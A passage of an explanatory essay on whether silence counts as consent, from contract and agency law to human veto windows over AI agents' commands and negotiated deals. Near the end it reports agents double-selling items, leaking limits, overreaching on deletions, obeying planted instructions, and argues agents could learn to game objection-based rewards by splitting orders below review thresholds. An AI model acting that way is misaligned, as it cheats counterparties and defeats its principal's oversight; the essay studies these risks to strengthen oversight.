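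Rickes said he received many work emails and had never seen the agreement. The company's records did not show that he had viewed the emails or clicked the link. On 5 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled unanimously that he had not agreed to arbitrate, according to Duane Morris' *You've Got Email* (2026). The court held that under California law "silence alone does not constitute assent".

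Five months earlier, the same court had ruled more favorably for a company in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026). People who say stalkers used Tile's Bluetooth trackers against them had sued the company. MLex's *Plaintiffs tell US appeals court they didn't agree to Tile's arbitration clause* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs admitted accepting two earlier versions of Tile's terms but said they never saw an October 2023 mass email about new terms. Tile argued that the email was enough notice even if it went to a spam folder (Atkins, 2026, *Tile Tells 9th Circ. To Send Stalking Victims' Suit To Arbitration*).

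The Ninth Circuit allowed Tile to change its terms by email. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, asks whether users are now on notice of everything in their spam folders. He also criticises the court for recognising that some issues were empirical, then avoiding them by citing an earlier remark that there is "very little empirical evidence" about what internet users expect.

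Rickes and the Tile users all said they had never seen the message. The two rulings are therefore easier to reconcile if the question is whether it is fair to hold someone to a message he could have read, rather than whether he actually agreed. Courts call this "inquiry notice", meaning enough warning to make a reasonable person look further. Tile's users already knew that its service came with terms. Neither ruling is binding precedent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Thermo Fisher may have hit "send"* says this of the Rickes decision, and the court marked its Tile decision "not for publication".

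The American judge Pierre Leval used the example of an apple stand to explain the effect of repetition. A visitor bites into an apple and only then sees a sign asking for 50 cents. He may not owe anything for that apple. But if he comes back every day, he can't keep taking apples for free on the grounds that he doesn't see the sign until after he bites into one.

### Pre-ticked boxes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to the use of personal data to be given by a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent.

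The leading case concerns Planet49, a German company that ran an online prize draw in 2013. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place cookies on users' devices and track them for advertising. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that leaving the box ticked was not consent. The court reasoned that a user might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box, so nobody could tell objectively whether the user had agreed.

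The GDPR also lets companies use some data without consent, for instance where they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests, and the person can then object. So a company may lawfully use a silent customer's data under an objection rule, but it can't claim that the customer consented.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

If a person (the principal) authorises an agent to make a deal, the deal binds her as soon as the agent makes it, and her later silence is irrelevant. Silence matters when the agent had no authority, because the principal can then *ratify* the deal, which makes it binding as if she had authorised it from the start.

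A principal can ratify a deal without saying so. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), her conduct is enough if it justifies a reasonable assumption that she consents. Such conduct can include keeping the deal's benefits or failing to object when a person who disapproved would be expected to speak up.

Suppose a company's buyer may spend up to $10,000 and orders a machine for $15,000. If the owner sees the true price, uses the machine and says nothing for a month, she has very likely ratified the purchase. Her silence does not ratify the $15,000 purchase if the buyer told her the machine cost $9,000, or if she never heard of the order, because she must know the material facts to ratify it.

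However, a principal can still be bound if she chooses not to learn the details. If the buyer writes that the machine cost more than he was allowed to spend, and the owner tells him to keep it without asking the price, she has knowingly taken a risk. A court can also find ratification if she knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but she went ahead without investigating. This standard is less demanding than Simmons's first condition, but she still has to know something about the deal.

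The law can also hold her to a deal to protect the seller. If she knows that the seller is spending money on the order because he mistakenly believes the buyer had authority, and she doesn't correct him, she may have to honour it even though she hasn't agreed to the purchase.

Deciding whether the agent had authority can be difficult. In *Knapke v. PeopleConnect*, a woman's lawyer accepted a website's terms while investigating her claim, and the question was whether that bound her. The lower court refused to order arbitration, but the Ninth Circuit set aside that decision and sent the case back, according to Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Client PeopleConnect*.

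These rules apply to AI agents mostly by analogy. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, and some statutes let programs form contracts that no human has reviewed. But the knowledge requirement is still a sensible test for any notice of a deal. If the notice doesn't mention that the agent exceeded its price limit, the user has no fair chance to accept or reject the deal.

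### An ambassador, a legislator and an AI user

Simmons's conditions give different results for different people who say nothing.

| Condition | NATO ambassador | Member of the European Parliament | User who never opens her AI agent's notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is being sought | Yes | Often not for a particular act | No |
| Has a definite, reasonable time to object | Usually | Usually two months, but for many acts at once | Only on paper |
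| Can tell when the time ends | Yes | Yes, if she is following the act | No |
| Can object easily | Yes, by letter | She can complain, but blocking takes 361 votes | Only if she knows there is something to object to |
| Faces no extreme penalty | Usually | Yes | Usually |

The ambassador is most like Simmons's board members. The time limit can be tight. In 2025, the allies had a single morning to object to the revised spending pledge, which was reasonable only because they had been arguing about the text for days.

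The penalty for objecting is harder to judge. Simmons gives examples at the extremes, a lost lift and a prison sentence, and President Trump's trade threat against Spain falls between them. A smaller ally that kept quiet for fear of such a threat might reasonably deny that it had consented freely. The ambassador's silence also commits her government, whatever she thinks of the text. If her instructions never arrived, NATO would adopt the text even though nobody in her capital had decided whether to accept it.

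The member of the European Parliament knows that delegated acts pass unless Parliament objects. But the Commission sent about one every two days in the 2019–2024 term, so she can't have made a choice about each. In this she resembles Edward's daydreamer, though the number of acts gives her a much better excuse.

She may also oppose an act that Parliament officially doesn't object to, because she couldn't find 360 colleagues to join her. Parliament's silence therefore doesn't show that its members consented, even those who read the act. The act's legal force comes from the EU treaty and the law that delegated the power to adopt it. Similarly, a state that stays silent on a new shipping rule must follow it because the state accepted the procedure when it joined the shipping treaty. In both cases, it would be misleading to say that everyone agreed to a measure just because nobody blocked it.

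The AI user has not consented to any particular deal, so it would be wrong for the software to record her silence as approval. A large cancel button and a generous refund policy satisfy the conditions about ease and penalties, but they don't help someone who doesn't know that a deal exists. She is in much the same position as Rickes with his four emails.

She may still have to honour the deals. If she knowingly chose a setting under which purchases of up to $100 go through after two days unless she objects, she accepted that some would go through unread. That choice can fairly bind her to an ordinary $60 purchase, just as joining the board can bind the daydreamer to the Tuesday date. It does not cover a $600 purchase or one whose notice misstated the price. If the setting was a pre-ticked box on the sign-up page, she may not have agreed even to the setting.

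## How well do people veto a machine's decision before a deadline?

Pilots and missile crews have supervised machines for decades, and programmers now supervise AI agents. All three groups have missed serious mistakes, even when the machine could not act without their approval. They know that decisions are coming and that they are supposed to check them, so they should still do much better than a user who can't veto anything because she never opens her AI agent's notices.

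### Approval and veto on a scale of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. They also set out a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer, ranging from the person deciding everything at the lowest level to the computer deciding and acting alone at the highest.

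At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action and carries it out unless the person stops it. Level 5 is affirmative consent and level 6 is an objection window, applied to one person and one machine. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 gave the person plenty of time to step in, but when Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, they allowed only "a restricted time to veto".

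The 2000 version also separated four jobs a machine can do: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine may need approval for the last job and still do the first three by itself. The person then has the final say but knows little about the decision beyond what the machine shows her.

Researchers call level 5 *management by consent* and level 6 *management by exception*. They sometimes also use the second term for machines that start acting at once and leave the operator to intervene.

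### Pilots who had to approve

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions, called clearances, about where and how high to fly. In the 1990s, engineers were planning to send clearances digitally, so that the aircraft's computer could propose how to carry them out and the pilot would only have to consent. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots would notice when they should refuse.

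In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents, each with a different problem. The paper describes two types of problem. In a "goal conflict", the clearance makes no sense, for example because it requires a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an "implementation conflict", the clearance is fine, but the computer does more or less than the pilot expects, or does it in an unwanted way.

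The pilots often missed the problems and let the computer go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts in which the computer did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) gives an example from Olson's doctoral research. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits programmed for the descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots tend to look at the displays they expect to change, so they check the runway and often don't notice that the limits are gone.

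Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed to spot an error still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another part of the research, pilots whose computer loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was following the clearance.

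In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation, so too much trust in machines does not seem to explain such mistakes. A pilot can distrust a computer in general and still not know what it is about to get wrong. Detection also didn't improve steadily with experience. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the system behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet seen enough to make up for it.

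The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiments were trained professionals who had to give explicit consent, so the results are strong evidence that required consent can be uninformed. Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so the results don't show whether the pilots would have done better or worse with a veto.

Most of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* preferred management by consent, where the automation needs their approval before it acts, mainly because they wanted control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, when they had a lot to do or when the task mattered less. The first two are questionable reasons to give up prior approval, since the pilots in the simulator missed more problems under time pressure.

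### Approval against veto

In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared management by consent with management by exception. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft searching for targets, both manually and under each rule. The computer's advice was always right for one group and right 95 per cent of the time for the other. The researchers did not tell participants which group they were in.

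Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both of the others. But participants' ratings of their workload, their awareness of the situation and their trust in the automation depended on the combination of rule, number of aircraft and reliability of the advice. The experiment therefore supports asking for approval, but it was small. The second group's advice was wrong only one time in 20, so those participants had few chances to catch a mistake. The aircraft and software of 2002 were also much simpler than today's.

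People can also miss a computer's errors when its decisions require their approval. The engineer Mary Cummings studied people using a simulated control system to supervise Tomahawk missiles in flight. According to ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, operators who had to approve the computer's choice became significantly less accurate when its recommendations were wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

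ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, uses a five-level version of the automation scale in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). At levels 3 and 4 the program selects the target. A human must approve the attack at level 3, but has only a restricted time to veto it at level 4. ICRAC considers both levels unacceptable. It argues that operators with little time to object would be even more prone to automation bias and could not stop to think. This is plausible and fits Cummings's result with unmanned aircraft, but that result concerns approval, so we can't infer from it how much worse a veto would be.

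### How long it takes to notice

A veto window has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and act. Just noticing the problem can take time. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach and had to hurry. They entered "R" into the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains. Olson writes that the crew needed almost a minute to realise they were flying the wrong way. The aircraft crashed into high ground.

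Nobody had explicitly asked the crew to approve that turn. But the error in direction was almost as large as possible, and a 30-second veto window would have closed before the crew noticed it.

Olson also summarises general research showing that people under time pressure use less information, give more weight to whatever seems most important and stick with their first strategy. High workload similarly narrows their attention, while very low workload makes them bored and inattentive. Cockpit automation has not removed this problem, because it tends to reduce work during the cruise, when pilots have little to do, and add work during departure and arrival, when they are already busy.

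Vetoing a machine's decision can also take more than one step, since a pilot who rejects a plan in mid-air needs another plan. In an earlier survey by Olson and Sarter, more than 75 per cent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, not taking manual control.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the soldiers operating the battery fired to defend themselves.

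A British military board of inquiry found that the Patriot missile crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In that time, they had few ways to discover that the system had misidentified the jet as a missile. They did not receive the Tornado's identification signal, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The computer's criteria for identifying a missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than identifying false alarms.

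The soldiers had to choose to fire, so their mistake was approving the decision rather than failing to veto it. But their approval added little to the computer's assessment, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer. Refusing was also risky, because if the object had really been a missile, it could have killed them while they waited for more information.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in 2005 and found that it operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

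With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a very good computer will raise mostly false alarms. If it had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been 41 false alarms and nine real missiles, so an operator would have been right to doubt most alarms. A longer countdown alone would not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado the information they needed to identify it. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

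### Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands

The largest current source of evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software. For most of its history, it asked users by default for approval before running a command or changing a file and waited for their answer, which is a form of management by consent.

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of Claude's requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls their waning attention "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented a plan for a task instead of a single command, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

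Many users had stopped answering prompts one by one. Half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that shows how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

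Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. In the Stillwater audit experiment, where customers had one letter to check and it was about their own money, 46 per cent reported a wrong balance when asked to reply whether or not it was correct.

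Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943. That would have raised the catch rate only from the check's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands the check missed and about 15 per cent of those it blocked. They therefore did worse on the commands where a second reviewer was most needed, but they caught only six of these, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

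Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own. A programmer might read a command more carefully if it could delete her company's database. Still, greater care would have to raise the human catch rate more than sixfold to close the gap. The software developer Willison (2026), commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would have got through auto mode, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode protects against attacks.

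Anthropic's figures from real use suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence. Of the manual-approval sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the flagged sessions in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't show how often sessions of each kind were flagged.

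*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a much smaller experiment, had 160 people start a mock exam registration. Some filled in the form themselves, some edited a computer's suggestion, and the rest could accept a complete registration, reject it or ask for another. People in the two groups with computer help finished faster, made fewer errors and intervened fewer times, but the share of people who intervened at all did not differ significantly between the three groups. The experiment was a master's project and counted only errors the website had already flagged, so it gives little evidence about whether people catch a machine's mistakes by themselves.

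### Programmers who watch and interrupt

Users who switch off the prompts can still stop the agent while it works, which is closer to management by exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions the share had passed 40 per cent. Meanwhile interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among fairly new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

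Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but aren't necessarily giving up oversight, because they watch the agent and step in when needed. The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that they have stopped watching. But part of that rise would happen anyway, because users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop an action, while those who answer every prompt can refuse it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions.

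Most interruptions don't seem to be vetoes of anything dangerous. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, which are too broad to show how many prevented real harm.

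A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

Interrupting an agent works fairly well in programming partly because programmers can test code and usually undo a bad change. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. It warns that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. A programmer who notices a mistake late can often restore the old version, but someone with a veto window has to notice the mistake before the window closes.

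### What an approval rate leaves out

A careless user might approve 97 per cent of commands, but so would a user who never makes a mistake if 3 commands in 100 deserved refusal. The approval rate therefore doesn't show the catch rate, and neither does a parliament's count of objections.

Users probably either catch a far larger share of dangerous commands in their own projects than the testers did, or refuse many commands for reasons other than danger, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. The testers in the experiment caught 13.6 per cent of the commands that deserved refusal. If users caught the same share and refused nothing else, a refusal rate of 3 per cent would mean that 22 per cent of all commands deserved refusal (3 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 22). That is hard to believe, since Anthropic says most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands.

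The same goes for the 39 per cent of plans that users reject. People probably read a plan more closely than the fortieth command they review in an afternoon, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better version. Without knowing which plans were bad, we can't say whether users were better at catching bad plans than bad commands.

Planting a known error solves this problem, as it did with the audit letters, but only for errors of that kind. Anthropic's testers saw commands that anyone who read them would recognize as dangerous. In real use, a command is often dangerous because it doesn't match what the user wanted. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of a project. Claude started deleting copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own computer.

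Automated checks are less reliable with cases like this. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for, Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who reads the prompt is better placed than any hired tester or automated check to judge whether she agreed. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. Its experiment measured how often people review carelessly when they get dozens of prompts, but did not test how well they would review a few important ones.

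## What does this record imply for human veto windows over AI-negotiated deals?

A deal notice is harder to judge than a command, whose effect a careful reader can usually predict, because the notice shows the terms the agent agreed to but not the terms it could have had. In one version of the market in Anthropic's Project Deal, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken folding bicycle for $65. In another, an agent running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. An owner who read "Sold for $38" would have had no reason to object unless he knew about the $65 sale.

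### How well agents negotiate for people

Anthropic ran four versions of that market at once. In two of them, it secretly gave each participant an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, at a median price of $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of those two versions and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

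In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with a person, an agent could predict which of two books that person would rank higher 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people, not because they traded badly. Some of the more cooperative agents also deliberately accepted books that their own person had ranked lower, so that everyone would take one home, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. A veto window suits problems like these because people can quickly tell when they don't want a book.

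A veto window offers much less protection against a poor price. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, four AI models each bought a product for a user with a private maximum price. If the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would take $60, a deal at $60 scores 1 and a deal at $100 scores 0. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models scored at or near zero. GPT-5.4, which gained most from instructions to push for the user, improved by only 0.12. A user whose agent paid $99 would see a price just under her limit, and the notice would not show that she could have paid $39 less.

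An agent's provider sometimes has a motive to get the user a worse deal. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 because its provider has an arrangement with the more expensive seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, shows that reaching an agreement is weak evidence of faithful representation. Its agents negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal. Liu counted a negotiation as faithful only if the agent made a deal within the principal's limits where one was possible, walked away where none was, stayed within its authority and kept the principal's secrets. The 17 models' rates of faithful negotiation ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. Together they reached 13,755 agreements, of which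 48 per cent involved at least one breach. Models that closed more deals tended to be more faithful, so the deal rate is a reasonable way to rank models, but it doesn't show whether an agent represented its principal faithfully in a particular deal.

Many of these breaches leave no trace in the final terms. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the company had offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but revealed that it would settle for $145, and the deal closed at $145. That was within the principal's limit, so a notice of the deal would have looked fine. (Liu's simulated counterparty always exploits such slips, whereas AI negotiators often fail to.)

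Other failures appear only when someone compares several deals. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents. All five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer without being told to cheat, and they did so more often when they had targets and deadlines. A seller could receive one notice that her agent had sold a phone for $200 and another for $210, and not realise that both were about the same phone.

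When Wang and colleagues told agents to exploit other traders, average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from sales of items the sellers never had. A principal who judged her agent by its earnings would have been pleased. Her veto lets her protect herself, but it doesn't protect a buyer if she is willing to let her agent cheat him.

These rates may not hold for the best current agents, which are stronger than the models tested. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that neither general capability nor existing safety training ensures that an agent protects its principal's interests, but that training against adversaries cut leaks of private information in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points.

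### How far the comparison with institutions holds

A principal can stop a deal alone, as an ally can at NATO, while a member of the European Parliament needs 360 colleagues to block anything. The principal risks at most annoying the seller, and she can't leave the objection to someone else, so the volunteer's dilemma doesn't arise. If institutions rarely object mainly because objecting is hard or unpleasant, we should expect individuals to object more often.

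But a person reviewing an agent's deals may have far more to read than Parliament does. Parliament received about 180 delegated acts a year between 2019 and 2024 and divided them among 20 committees with staff. A business whose agent closed 400 deals a week would get more than 100 times as many notices and might have only one person to check them. Most people make far fewer deals, and participants in Project Deal took part in only about five each during the week. Still, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those that involve people.

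Attention is already scarce at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Making agents wait for people also slows work. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

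A principal is also less likely to get a warning. A delegated act is public and applies to everyone in an industry, so one farmer or airline that reads it carefully can alert the rest. A private deal affects few people, and the person who knows most about it often gained from it. A seller who was overpaid for a bicycle won't report it, just as Iraq's suppliers didn't report their own kickbacks. A buyer whose promised phone went to someone else will complain, but probably after the window has closed.

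A fault in an AI agent may affect thousands of users in the same way, so the agent's provider could spot a pattern across their deals that no single user could see. But some failures arise between agents from different organisations, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single organisation's controls can address those.

### Would an agent learn to avoid deals its principal would refuse?

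Officials sometimes drop a proposal because they expect an objection. If AI agents did the same, a principal who rarely objected might have good reason to be satisfied.

An agent should in some ways find it easier to learn from objections than an official does, because an official may have policies to defend, while an agent needs no stake in a deal beyond the goals its developers and user have given it. It can store every objection and apply it to the next deal within seconds. It can also ask the user questions, which Liu's simulated principal always answered and which took only one turn in the negotiation. A person who objects once and explains "I already own a snowboard" might prevent every later mistake of that sort.

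The trouble is that objections show only what the principal noticed. Suppose she reads one deal in ten and recognises 80 per cent of the harmful deals she reads. She then objects to 8 per cent of all harmful deals and lets 92 per cent pass. If the agent's developers reward it with one point for every deal that goes through and deduct *P* points for every objection, a deal that is certain to be harmful earns on average

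0.92 − 0.08*P*.

That is negative only if *P* is more than 11.5. If an objection merely cancels out one success, harmful deals still pay.

Selective reading makes this worse. If she opens only notices of deals above $100, she never objects to a deal at $95. An agent trained to minimise objections may then come to favour deals at $95, or split a $180 order in two, even if nobody designed it to deceive her. Anthropic's list of known weaknesses in agents includes "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

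None of these experiments gave agents a long series of objections to learn from, so they don't show which tendency would be stronger. Much will depend on the software, since an agent that keeps no memory between deals and gets no further training won't learn anything from an objection. An agent that does learn from objections has less opportunity to learn merely what goes unnoticed if it is also told about bad deals discovered after the deadline and the results of thorough checks on a random sample of deals.

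### Four hundred deals a week

Suppose an agent closes 400 deals a week for a small company, and 2 per cent of them, or eight, are harmful. The owner reads 40, chosen at random. On average these include 0.8 harmful deals, and she spots 80 per cent of those, or 0.64. She has no objection to any good deal she reads.

| Average per week | Unread deals pass | Unread deals lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful deals stopped | 0.64 | 7.84 |
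| Harmful deals that go through | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| Good deals that go through | 392 | 39.2 |
| Good deals lost | 0 | 352.8 |

Letting unread deals lapse, rather than approving them by default, stops 7.2 more harmful deals but loses 352.8 good ones. It is worthwhile only if the average harmful deal costs more than 49 times what the average good one gains. If the average good deal is worth $5, the average harmful one would have to cost more than $245.

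As in the earlier example of 100 deals, this threshold depends on the share of unread deals that are harmful, not on how well she spots them.

In practice she may not let 360 deals lapse. When her stock fails to arrive, she is likely to select everything in the queue and click "approve". The 7.36 harmful deals then go through as before, and the only change is that the record now shows more than 399 approvals from her. If she clears the queue this way every other week, lapsing stops an average of 3.6 more harmful deals a week and loses about 176 good ones. Both figures are half what they would be if she let the deals lapse every week, so the threshold is still 49.

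Ignoring most notices may be sensible. When unread deals pass, a user prevents an average of 0.016 harmful deals by reading one more notice. If each harmful deal costs $245 and each notice takes three minutes to read, she saves about $78 an hour. If each harmful deal costs $30, she saves less than $10 an hour. Reading all 400 notices would take 20 hours. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people who use agents to trade some decision quality for less effort in this way.

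She would gain more from choosing more carefully which deals to read. Suppose an automated check picks out 40 suspicious deals that include six of the eight harmful ones. She would then stop 4.8 harmful deals instead of 0.64, without losing any good ones. Letting the 360 unread deals lapse would also make less sense, because only two of them would be harmful, and the threshold would rise from 49 to 179.

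An average of eight harmful deals a week could also mean none for 49 weeks and 400 in the fiftieth, after a faulty update or an attack. In Liu's benchmark, models obeyed an instruction planted in the other side's message in 5 to 57 per cent of the negotiations where it appeared. 凤凰网 describes a similar attempt in research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One agent tried to trick the other into revealing private information.

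Random reading works very well against a general breakdown. If all 400 deals were harmful and the owner caught only 13.6 per cent of the 40 she read, the rate for testers in Anthropic's experiment, she would miss every one in about one week out of 350, assuming her chance of noticing each was independent. But this works only if she reads them before the deadline and her first objection pauses everything else the agent has pending.

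### When the deal becomes binding

A veto window works only if the principal isn't already bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, lets two programs make a contract by themselves. Every American state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction*, a contract can exist "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

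If a buyer's agent writes "Deal!" and then gives the buyer two days to object, the buyer may already owe the money. To avoid this, the agent has to tell the seller, before agreeing to the deal, that there will be no contract until the window closes.

Under Zambia's *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009) law, terms don't bind a party that deals with an electronic agent unless a human representing that party could have reviewed them beforehand. The terms only have to be "capable of being reviewed", so a notice that arrived in time but was never opened might be enough.

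The American model law also has a rule on mistakes, but the text in West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* covers only mistakes that a person makes herself while using somebody else's program. Commentators sometimes describe the rule too broadly. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says users can reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* gives a similar account.

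For example, a customer who types 10 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering program may be able to cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct the number. Under the Maine wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Electronic agent Clause in Contracts*, she must also promptly notify the shop and take reasonable steps to return the goods. If her own agent orders 10 by mistake, the error isn't hers and the agent isn't the shop's, so on a plain reading the rule doesn't help her. She might argue that she made the error in her instructions and that the agent belongs to the company that provides it, but her contract is with the shop, not that company.

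The parties can make a contract binding at once and give the buyer a period to cancel, instead of delaying the contract. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases from businesses, without giving a reason. This is still an objection window, because the purchase stands if the buyer does nothing, but the protection starts after the deal is made.

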